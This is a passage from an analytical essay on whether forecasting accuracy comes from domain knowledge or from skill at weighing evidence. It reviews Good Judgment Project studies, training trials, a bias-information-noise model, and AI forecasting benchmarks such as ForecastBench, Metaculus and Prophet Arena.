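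The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because they all depended on how quickly AI improved in general. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column treats the results as independent, and makes the outcomes about 65 times more probable on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. The fair ratio is probably closer to those for single questions, which range from about 2 to 4.

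The tournament gave participants months to exchange arguments and paid them to persuade each other, so superforecasters had a good chance to learn the experts' main facts about AI. They still gave less than half the probability that the experts did. Missing information alone can't easily explain this disagreement, unless the experts' advantage was a feel for the field that they could not write down.

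### AI progress since then

Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. His example is that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year.

By November 2026, AI forecasting systems had matched or beaten top humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander calls AI progress an anomaly because methods that work in every other field seem to fail there. Some experts he mentions don't think there is a problem. They have a point to the extent that the yearly misses share a cause, as the four results in the tournament did, because a forecaster who is wrong about the general pace of AI will be wrong about almost every question that depends on it.

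Good forecasters usually start from a base rate or the current trend. In the 2022 tournament, rules that did only this beat most people. This approach works less well when progress is accelerating, and recognizing the acceleration takes knowledge of AI. Leech and Yagudin had raised a similar possibility before the tournament, giving a 40% chance that expertise would help substantially in machine learning. They suggested recruiting capable machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting.

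The experts' average of 24.6% shows how limited the payoff was, however. They knew the field and still thought that what happened was unlikely.

### What a tie between the groups can mean

Specialists and generalists could score the same even if knowledge and skill at weighing evidence both matter, because the specialists' advantage in knowledge could cancel out the generalists' advantage in skill. The example with two clues per question shows how.

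Suppose a generalist finds only one of the two clues for each question and reads it correctly, forecasting 80% or 20%. This gives a Brier score of 0.160. A specialist finds both clues. When they agree, he correctly forecasts 94% or 6%. When they conflict, he should forecast 50%, but he favours the clue that fits his preferred theory and forecasts 86% or 14%. His Brier score is also 0.160, so you can't tell from the total scores that he has twice as much information as the generalist but judges it less accurately.

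Calibration and resolution would distinguish the specialist from the generalist here. The specialist's resolution is 0.132 and his calibration error is 0.042, while the generalist's are 0.090 and 0. Real cases are less clear because noise also lowers resolution, so a specialist whose answers to the same question changed from day to day could look like someone who knew less. Still, researchers who publish only overall accuracy leave out the data most relevant to the two abilities.

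The groups also differ in many ways besides knowledge and aggregation skill. Superforecasters have answered many scored questions, are used to thinking in percentages, and enjoy forecasting enough to do it as a hobby. As Collins notes, many of Tetlock's experts probably answered off the top of their heads, and participants in the long-range exercise judged 21 countries over three periods in about an hour. One reader commenting on the review wondered whether the volunteers beat the analysts simply because the volunteers were paid with $150 gift cards.

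How researchers select forecasters may matter most in these comparisons. They chose superforecasters from thousands of people for their accurate forecasts, and experts for their degrees and jobs. When superforecasters beat the average expert, this shows that a good track record predicts accuracy better than a doctorate does. To learn what expertise adds, researchers would have to select experts by track record too. Leech and Yagudin estimate a one-in-three chance that experts with basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly can match the best forecasters.

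Tetlock's 2005 study compared the same people's forecasts inside and outside their own fields, so effort, practice and selection were much the same in both. Specialist knowledge of politics and economics still added little to accuracy. But Tetlock hadn't chosen anyone for skill at turning facts into probabilities, so the study varied only domain knowledge.

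## Does forecasting skill transfer between subjects, and can it be taught?

If probability judgment is a separate skill from domain knowledge, people who are good at it in one subject should be good at it in others, and they should be able to improve without learning new facts. Most of the evidence on both points comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers tested volunteer forecasters' reasoning and knowledge before they began forecasting and randomly assigned some to a short course in probability.

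### What the most accurate forecasters had in common

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 volunteers who took part in both of the tournament's first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. All had a degree, and they answered 121 questions on average. The researchers compared each person's scores with others' on the same questions, so choosing easy questions gave no advantage.

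| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question (how often the person updated) | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Pattern reasoning test | 0.23 |
| Current affairs tests (first and second year) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Test of resisting tempting wrong answers | 0.15 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |

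These measures overlap, so Mellers and colleagues also put them into regressions. With training and teamwork held constant, a forecaster who was one standard deviation better at reasoning was 0.18 standard deviations more accurate, and one who was one standard deviation higher in political knowledge was 0.15 more accurate. Open-mindedness no longer made a reliable difference. When they added the measures of effort, updating had by far the largest coefficient, 0.45, and time spent had 0.13. The tests of reasoning, knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10% of the differences in accuracy between people, while updating and time spent explained about 29%.

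Knowledge and reasoning therefore seem to matter about equally, but the comparison is rough. The knowledge tests covered general current affairs, with true-or-false items such as whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had settled their border dispute. They didn't measure whether someone forecasting Greece's credit rating knew much about Greece. They were also less reliable than the pattern reasoning test, and lower reliability tends to shrink a correlation. Knowing the subject of a particular question could matter much more than the correlation of 0.15 suggests.

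Updating is even harder to classify. Forecasters who update often must read the news, which is research, and then decide how much to change their forecasts, which is aggregation. Updating also has a built-in scoring advantage, because the scores cover every day a question is open and questions get easier as the deadline approaches. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast on a question, accuracy was no longer linked to updating but was still strongly linked to reasoning, knowledge, teamwork and training.

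### The same people on different questions

Mellers and colleagues sorted their forecasting questions by region, by format and by how long they stayed open, and scored each person separately in each category. People who did well in one category tended to do well in the others, and a single underlying trait accounted for a large share of the variation. If weighing evidence depended mainly on knowing a subject, as the third view holds, people who forecast well about Europe might have been mediocre on China. The researchers also picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years.

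In IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, one of the competing research teams compared forecasters' past accuracy with their personal traits as predictors of later accuracy. The team tested its forecasters' reasoning, thinking style, political knowledge and overconfidence. In the 2018 season, these tests, along with age, sex and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between volunteers. In 2019, when the team used paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, they explained 11%. Adding people's records on questions that had already closed raised the share explained to 57% after 80 questions in 2018 and 53% after 200 questions in 2019. After only 20 questions, past performance already predicted accuracy better than the tests did.

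So good forecasters have a lasting advantage that tests of intelligence and general knowledge mostly fail to capture. This could be skill at weighing evidence or a habit of hard work. In 2018, until about 40 questions had closed, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. Some of the tests were also poor measures, and the shortened political quiz of 2019 had a reliability of zero.

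Both tournaments also kept to world affairs, broadly defined. Forecasting both Latin American elections and Chinese growth is a fairly mild test of transfer, because somebody who reads a good newspaper every day will be prepared for both. Neither tournament shows whether the same people would do well on subjects such as clinical trials or football.

### Problems that need no knowledge of politics

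*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested superforecasters on laboratory puzzles, which were further from their usual forecasting questions. In two surveys six months apart, it compared them with regular forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania.

The second survey had five problems in Bayesian reasoning. In one problem, the first jar holds 10 chocolate-chip cookies and 30 plain ones, and the second holds 20 of each. Fred picks a jar at random and takes out a plain cookie. A plain cookie is 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5 times as probable from the first jar, so the odds that he chose that jar are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. All the numbers needed are in the question, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The table shows how many people came within one percentage point of the right answer.

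| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the part that the scanner flagged really cracked? | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Did the black ball come from the first urn? | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Does a woman with a positive mammogram have cancer? | 8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Did the plain cookie come from the first jar? | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
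| Does a person with a positive test have HIV? | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters were about twice as likely as regular forecasters to solve a Bayesian reasoning problem correctly. But roughly half of their answers were wrong, and their wrong answers were about as far off as everyone else's. Most superforecasters couldn't calculate the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram, even with every number they needed, so they evidently don't do exact Bayesian arithmetic when they forecast an election.

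The other tasks gave similar but less clear results. In one, a patient very probably had a certain disease, and the result of a further test couldn't change the treatment. Among superforecasters, 71% correctly declined the test, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 38% of students. Superforecasters also distinguished more sharply between phrases such as "almost impossible" and "almost certain" when turning them into numbers. In a spy game that required choosing the two most useful pieces of evidence, 41% of superforecasters chose well, but the other groups did almost as well and the difference could have been due to chance.

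Mellers and colleagues combined the measures in each survey into one score, which correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. They concluded that good judgment may be more of a single ability than psychologists had thought. Individuals' scores on the separate measures correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.20 on average, although such short tests can't be very reliable.

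The comparison is flawed because the two groups differed in other ways. The regular forecasters had worked alone without any training in probability, whereas the superforecasters had worked in teams and scored higher on intelligence tests. The puzzle results therefore show that people who forecast well also reason better about probability in the abstract, but they don't show that this reasoning makes their forecasts good.

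### A course in probability

Random assignment avoids that problem. In each year of the tournament, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to a course of less than an hour or to no course. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the two groups over all four years.

The first version taught forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened, look at historical trends, average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed and watch for common biases. It also explained how calibration differs from resolution. By the third year, the researchers had turned the course into ten guidelines with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, the first six on reasoning and the last four on politics.

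| Letter | Guideline |
|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes: start from how often events of this kind happen |
| H | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Post-mortem analysis of past forecasts |
| S | Select the right questions to answer (in the fourth year, decide how much effort each one deserves) |
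| K | Know the power players and their preferences |
| N | Norms and protocols of institutions |
| O | Other perspectives should inform forecasts |
| W | Wildcards, accidents and black swans |

The trained group was more accurate every year. The scores below use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Year | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
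| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The course contained no facts about Syria, bond markets or anything else on the question list. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the two groups should have started with about equal knowledge. So the trained forecasters did better because of what the hour-long course taught them about forecasting in general. The separate-skill view predicts this result, which is hard to explain if differences in knowledge account for nearly all differences in accuracy.

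The guidelines about politics don't seem to have added much. The gain from training was larger in the two years before the researchers introduced them, although the course format and the mix of volunteers changed at the same time. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which guidelines they had used in explaining a forecast. The guideline on comparison classes was the only one associated with significantly better scores. Post-mortems were associated with worse scores, probably because people hold them after bad forecasts. The reasoning guidelines as a group predicted accuracy, but the political ones didn't. However, people chose which guidelines to use, and those who found a good comparison class may have had easier questions.

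In the first year, another randomly chosen group took a course on scenarios instead, which taught people to question their assumptions, identify the main causes and consider best and worst cases. It improved scores by 11%, about the same as the course in probability. Chang and colleagues had modelled the scenario course closely on training that intelligence analysts already received. It began with the rule that probabilities must add up, which Tetlock's experts had broken in their scenarios for Canada. Neither course taught domain facts, but because both helped about equally, it is hard to tell which lessons improved the scores, or whether any reminder to think carefully would have helped.

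The analysis may overstate the benefit of training because it included only people who had answered more than 30 questions in the year, a condition applied after random assignment. If the course put off some of the less committed volunteers, the remaining trained group would look better for that reason alone. The trained group in the analysis was the smaller one in three of the four years, but not in the second, when the gain was largest.

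Practice without training did little to improve accuracy. Volunteers who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, and in the third year the untrained veterans did somewhat worse than the untrained newcomers. This doesn't fit well with the idea that forecasters learn mainly by forecasting and seeing the results, as bridge players seem to.

### Analysts and language models

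Unlike the volunteers, professional analysts have bosses to please. They often make vague verbal forecasts, so they seldom get clear feedback. They become quicker to raise alarms after critics accuse them of missing a threat, and slower after a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers have called this cycle accountability ping-pong. A course in probability may not fix these problems.

Intelligence analysts make mistakes that training might reduce. A 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and others found that the wording of risky options affected analysts' choices more than college students' choices. *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* (Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) advises intelligence agencies to select good forecasters, train them, organize them into effective teams and consider replacing verbal probabilities with numbers. Mandel also reported in 2015 that teaching analysts to structure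 information improved their Bayesian judgments. This supports the idea that the skill can be taught to professionals, but solving Bayesian problems is quite different from forecasting events such as coups.

Training can also improve language models' forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about politics, business, science and sport. For each question, the model received only information from before a cutoff date and wrote eight forecasts, and the training reinforced those that scored better than the average of the eight. On 965 other questions, again with evidence supplied, the version rewarded with the Brier score improved its own Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165, or 11%.

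Most of the change was in calibration. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.057, while the model ranked an event that happened above one that didn't 75% of the time, up from 72%. In Sanders's terms, the model got much better at labelling and slightly better at sorting. It could have made much of this improvement just by learning that about 27% of the events in the question set happened, and the trained models did shift many of their forecasts towards low probabilities.

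### Splitting accuracy into bias, information and noise

The course might have helped people find more facts, corrected a tendency to estimate too high or too low, or made their estimates less erratic. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a model to distinguish these explanations. It extends the partial information model, in which forecasters disagree only because they have different information.

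A coin game shows what the three terms mean. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. With no information about the results, the right answer is 25%.

- Anna hears the result of the first toss, so she says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome. That variation is information.
- Ben also hears the first toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time. He says 60% or 0%, which averages 30% instead of 25%. That is bias.
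- Carla hears about a toss from some other game and thinks it is the first toss of this one. She says 50% or 0%, which averages 25%, but her forecasts have nothing to do with the outcome. That is noise.

For real events, the model keeps the normally distributed total of many signals, here called z, with its variance of 1. The difference is that z now has a mean m that matches the base rate. (In the tournament data, about 19% of events happened, which puts m at about −0.88.) A forecaster has an impression x of the total, and three numbers describe it:

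- Bias, β, is the average of x minus the average of z.
- Information, γ, is the covariance of x with z. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would allow perfect forecasts.
- Noise, ν, is the rest of the variance of x, so that the variance of x is γ + ν.

The forecaster's probability is then

p = Φ(x / √(1 − γ))

This is the formula from the partial information model, with γ as the share of the signals the forecaster uses. The new assumption is that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, so they treat x as if it contained only information.

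Noise can make forecasts much less accurate. With even odds and no bias, a forecaster with γ = 0.4 and no noise has an expected Brier score of 0.185. Adding noise of 0.4 raises it to 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

Bias, information and noise can be estimated from many people's forecasts of many events, but not from forecasts of a single event. A group that says "yes" more often than events happen has an upward bias. The variation in its forecasts that correlates with outcomes is information, and the rest is noise. Satopää and colleagues used between 87 and 191 yes-or-no questions for each comparison, reworded so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Their main analysis used the forecasts people held 30 days before each question closed.

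The last step is to divide the improvement in the Brier score among bias, information and noise. Because the three interact, each one's share depends on the order in which they change. Between untrained individuals and superforecasters, estimated information (γ) rises from 0.32 to 0.60 and estimated noise (ν) falls from 1.02 to 0.28. If we ignore bias and assume even odds to simplify the arithmetic, the expected score improves from 0.293 to 0.193. If noise falls first, it accounts for 0.057 of the improvement and information for 0.044. If information rises first, it accounts for only 0.034, because noise obscures part of it, and the fall in noise accounts for 0.067. Satopää and colleagues average over every possible order, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value, which here gives 0.062 for noise and 0.039 for information.

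The next table applies this to the real data. The shares are percentages of the improvement that the model accounts for.

| Comparison | Brier score | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Joining a team, untrained people | 0.22 to 0.18 | 26% | 14% | 59% |
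| Joining a team, trained people | 0.19 to 0.14 | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 30% | 19% | 51% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 0.19 to 0.08 | 32% | 17% | 50% |

Noise has the largest share in every row. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the course to reduce biases such as ignoring base rates. They suspect that the course gave people a finer sense of the probability scale, for instance that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 while 90% means only 9 to 1. They also concluded that superforecasters owe their accuracy more to discipline than to unusually clever reading of the news.

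A simple comparison supports the emphasis on error. Someone who said 19% on every question would have scored about 0.15. Untrained people working alone scored around 0.2, so they would have done better to ignore everything they knew and repeat the base rate. (They couldn't have known the exact rate in advance, but they could have guessed that most things on the list wouldn't happen.)

### How far to trust the split

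The 0% for training people who worked alone is the most useful number in the table for judging whether the skills are separate. Their forecasts improved, but their estimated information was 0.34 with or without the course. As in the partial information model, this figure combines having a fact with giving it weight. That is usually a drawback, but here it strengthens the result, because an unchanged figure suggests that the course didn't lead people to find more facts or to draw more from the ones they had.

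Noise is also a broad category in this model, covering any variation in forecasts that is uncorrelated with the outcome. It includes giving 60% on Monday and 40% on Tuesday with no news in between, which is close to what the lens model's consistency measure tracks. It also includes overconfidence and, because each group gets a single noise figure, steady disagreement between members, as when one always expects war and another never does.

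Some of that noise comes from ignorance. Jonas misread the dockworkers' threat because he didn't know the union. Across many questions and many forecasters like him, such misreadings would err in different directions and so count as noise. A high share for noise therefore shows that forecasters respond to the wrong things, but we can't tell from it whether better reasoning or better knowledge would fix the problem.

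The model also assumes that people are unaware of their own noise. A forecaster with γ = 0.4 and noise of ν = 0.4 who knew about the noise would give more cautious forecasts. The data couldn't distinguish these from the forecasts of a less informed person with no noise and γ = 0.4² / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.2. Satopää and colleagues make the assumption because without it the data don't determine unique values for the three numbers. They argue that people who want a good Brier score will already have removed any error they know about.

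They also tested the method on data that break their other assumptions, simulating events that depend on one another and signals with more extreme values than a normal distribution would usually produce. The method still recovered the true numbers fairly well. They acknowledge that the noise term might include systematic effects that the model leaves out. The results hint at a misfit, since the model accounts for a 47% improvement from untrained individuals to superforecasters, while the actual scores improved by about 58%.

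*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) applied the same model to pooling and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. This revises the account in the 2014 paper, because averaging would have had no noise to remove if forecasters had differed only in their information.

### Are superforecasters just clever people who work harder?

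One could accept most of these findings and still doubt that weighing evidence is a separate skill. Superforecasters may be intelligent people who enjoy forecasting, read more and check their forecasts more often. They answered more questions and updated more often than other forecasters. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) attributes their success to ability, task-specific skills, motivation and a stimulating environment, and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

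Intelligence is the weaker half of this objection. Its correlation with accuracy was only about 0.2, and in the first two years the correlation between pattern reasoning and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Intelligence is also hardly a rival explanation, because a general reasoning ability that helps equally with questions about Greek debt and bird flu is very close to what people mean by a separate aggregation skill.

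Extra research is a more serious rival explanation, because it would produce the same pattern of transfer. Someone who reads for an hour before every forecast will beat someone who reads for five minutes, in every region and every year. Superforecasters' estimated information was 0.60, nearly twice the 0.32 of untrained individuals, and their teammates supplied them with articles and arguments. In the model, information accounts for only 17% of their lead, but some of the noise they avoided may have been misreadings that more research would have cleared up.

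The training trials give the best evidence that training does more than make people work harder. Trained and untrained forecasters reported spending about the same time on the tournament, 3.7 and 4.1 hours a week. Trained people updated more often, especially in the third year, when they made 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained people. Chang and colleagues estimated how much of the benefit came from the extra updating. In the first year it was about 0.02 standard deviations out of a total gap of 0.12, and in two of the four years they found no reliable effect from updating.

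But the trials establish only a small benefit from training. In the bias, information and noise model, training people who worked alone improved their expected score by 7%, compared with a 47% gap between untrained individuals and superforecasters. Teamwork, also randomly assigned, improved it by another 14% to 18%. The project chose superforecasters for their results, so the rest of their lead could come from talent for weighing evidence, hours of reading or both.

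## Do more facts make AI forecasters more accurate?

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best people. As with superforecasters, the question is whether their accuracy comes from finding facts or from weighing them. This is easier to test in AI systems, because researchers can run the same model twice on the same question, once with a piece of information and once without it, while a person can't forget an article on request.

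### Level with the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks in a benchmark called ForecastBench. Software generates half of the questions from data series (for example, will the Philippines have more riots than usual over a set period?). The other half come from sites where people forecast or trade on events (for example, will the United States report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu by the end of the year?).

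In autumn 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than AI models. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and expected AI to catch up in about November 2026. AI caught up sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026. It found that the accuracy of the top system, built by Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and neither did the accuracy of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

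The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The 2026 systems have never faced them on the same questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, adds in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that these people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This matters because the tournament research linked both teamwork and updating to accuracy. The institute accepts that its comparison gets less reliable with time and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

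Metaculus, a forecasting website, has ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as AI bots and hides their answers from the bots. It compares the professionals' pooled forecast with that of the ten best bots, using a score on which zero means a tie. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, on 99 shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals did better as individuals, with nine of the ten beating every bot in the spring and four doing so in the summer.

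It is hard to tell from these totals why the bots improved. Cassi's system writes sub-questions and search queries, collects and filters recent articles, has several models forecast, and uses another model to turn their reasoning into a final number. Its developers had been improving how it gathers, organizes and combines information, and any of those changes could have raised its score. A model may also remember useful facts from its training without searching. On half of ForecastBench's questions, it helps to look up data and work out base rates, which the institute thinks suits language models especially well.

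Part of the Metaculus data comes closer to holding the available facts constant. Metaculus runs its own bots, which all use the same prompt, and those in the spring's top 12 also used the same news service. Two models appeared in that top 12 twice, once with extra reasoning and once without. GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62 points with it and 6.47 without, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.94 and 6.20. Extra reasoning about much the same news seems to have helped, as one would expect if weighing evidence matters, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the gains could be luck.

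### A market price in the prompt

For market questions, ForecastBench gives AI systems the price from the site the question came from. This price serves as a probability and is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. On market questions, it scored better than every other model, including newer ones.

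*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses the institute's published data to measure how much the price affects accuracy. The institute runs its own simple models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. The typical run scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 pairs of runs.

Information had a very large effect, but a model that submitted the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. The models got roughly 85% of the available benefit and lost the rest through poor aggregation, moving away from the price when it was a better forecast than their own.

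A price also differs from most facts because it is already a forecast, made by traders who have read the news and judged what it implies. A model that copies the price doesn't have to weigh the evidence itself. The 16-point gain therefore shows the value of the traders' judgment, and a list of the facts behind the price might have helped much less.

Dominus then tested whether any entry on the benchmark beats the market. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for multiple testing. Two came close, with Cassi's system beating the market's Brier score by 0.022 and the superforecasters' median beating it by 0.017. Both results are statistically significant without the correction, and Dominus thinks it fair to leave the correction out because other people had singled out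 those two entries beforehand.

Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but ForecastBench scores entries against the price on the day forecasts are due, ten days newer than the one in the prompt. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so an entry could beat the price it saw and still lose to the newer one. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 69 did better than copying the older price would have, though some of those may only have been lucky.

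The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because these systems can look things up with tools. It had also been open about the advantage. As Dominus notes, *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the top models all had the crowd's forecast on market questions and that the best model without it was less accurate. In its July announcement, the institute said that its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Dominus mostly objects to people repeating the headline without the caveats.

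There is some evidence that AI systems rely on market prices when they can find them. Similar forecasts alone don't prove copying, since two good forecasters who read the same news should reach similar numbers. But Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market, and its explanations listed market trackers as its main source. Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but on a single event, forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.006.

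The superforecasters in the 2024 round also had the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. They still beat the market by more than chance would easily explain, which suggests that they added some information or judgment of their own.

### Prophet Arena

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, built a benchmark called Prophet Arena to study the stages of a forecast separately. It takes its questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on events. A single search program collects the news for each question, and every model gets the same articles and the same prices, so no model can win by searching better. (Liptay and colleagues' frozen store of web pages serves a similar purpose.)

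On 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sport, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the prediction market. Some models beat the market when the result was still far off, but the market did better as the result got close and traders reacted to fresh news. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts from the last three hours because those would mostly measure who had the latest information.

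The models were then tested on their memory of 100 events from before each model's training ended. They did best on entertainment and badly on politics and on climate and weather, where they often remembered something false. They also differed a lot in how well their claims to remember an event matched their accuracy. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it said it recalled, while Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognize events in every subject and were wrong about nearly all those in politics and weather.

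Even correct recall was imprecise. When asked which song topped the US chart on 13 July 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled that Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire" had replaced a Morgan Wallen song, but that happened on the chart dated 15 July.

Models did poorly in some subjects partly because of the questions. The weather questions were about things like Miami's highest temperature on a particular day, and many of the political ones were about President Biden's approval rating on a given date. A political scientist wouldn't know those ratings either but could still forecast an election well. Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether poor recall leads to poor forecasts, so their test shows that models' knowledge varies by subject but not how much that variation hurts their forecasts.

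The experiment on information is more useful here. On 100 events, the models forecast under four conditions:

- with neither news nor market prices, they had the worst Brier scores;
- with news alone, they did better than with nothing;
- with market prices alone, they did almost as well as with both;
- with both, they had the best scores, and the scores varied much less.

At first sight, this supports the view that accuracy depends mostly on information, since the same models became more accurate when they had more of it. The small gain from adding news to a market price also fits that view. Traders have read the news, so the price already reflects most of it, and a forecaster who changed a forecast a lot after each article would be counting the same evidence twice.

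The value of news also depended on the subject. News helped more in politics than in entertainment or sport. The models recalled most about entertainment and little about politics, so news may help most when it fills a gap in a model's knowledge. With so few events and subjects, that is only a guess. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that political events can be interpreted in several ways, which makes a variety of sources more useful.

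Models that were given market prices tended to be more cautious than the market. When the market was almost certain of an event, Llama 4 Scout rarely gave as high a probability. This looks like the conservatism Edwards found in people, but the evidence covers only events that happened. A model that subtracted ten percentage points from every price would look too cautious on those events and too bold on events that didn't happen. Testing whether the models underreacted would require checking both kinds of event.

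Yang and colleagues had an AI judge read each model's explanations and rate five stages of the work on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows these ratings and the models' Brier scores on all 1,367 events.

| Model | Choosing sources | Extracting evidence | Combining evidence | Matching the number to the reasoning | Recognizing uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.94 | 0.184 |
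| Grok 4 | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 3.75 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.66 | 3.19 | 3.67 | 3.74 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.97 | 2.88 | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.87 | 0.219 |

Llama 4 Scout is weakest at everything. The other four models are within 0.3 points of each other on choosing sources and extracting evidence, but differ by up to 1.2 points on combining it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got the same rating for extracting evidence, but GPT-5 was rated almost a point higher for combining it. Yang and colleagues conclude that once models can find and read evidence competently, further gains depend mostly on reasoning.

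This result favours a separate aggregation skill more than any other in Prophet Arena, but there are reasons to discount it. Every model received the same articles, so differences in research had little chance to appear. The judge could rate only a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its forecast. People who rated 170 of the forecasts differed from the judge by less than half a point on average. That is smaller than the gap in combining evidence but larger than most of the other gaps. The higher-rated reasoning also brought little gain in accuracy. GPT-5 was 0.8 points ahead of Grok 4 on combining evidence but only 0.005 ahead on the Brier score, which is within the margin of error.

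### News that made forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that adding relevant news often made models' forecasts worse, which suggests that accuracy depends on more than facts. They gave four models 150 questions from prediction sites, 25 in each of six subjects, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence level. They then asked again with up to ten news excerpts from before each question opened.

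Their Brier scores have a problem. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had always been on the same side of 50% as its answers, its score could not have been worse than 0.34 (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1). The model probably sometimes gave its confidence in a "no", which was then scored as the probability of a "yes". The table therefore gives the share of correct answers, which this mix-up doesn't affect, averaged over the four models. It also gives the Brier scores of GPT-5, which show no obvious sign of the mix-up.

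| Subject | Right answers without news | Right answers with news | GPT-5's Brier score without news | GPT-5's Brier score with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

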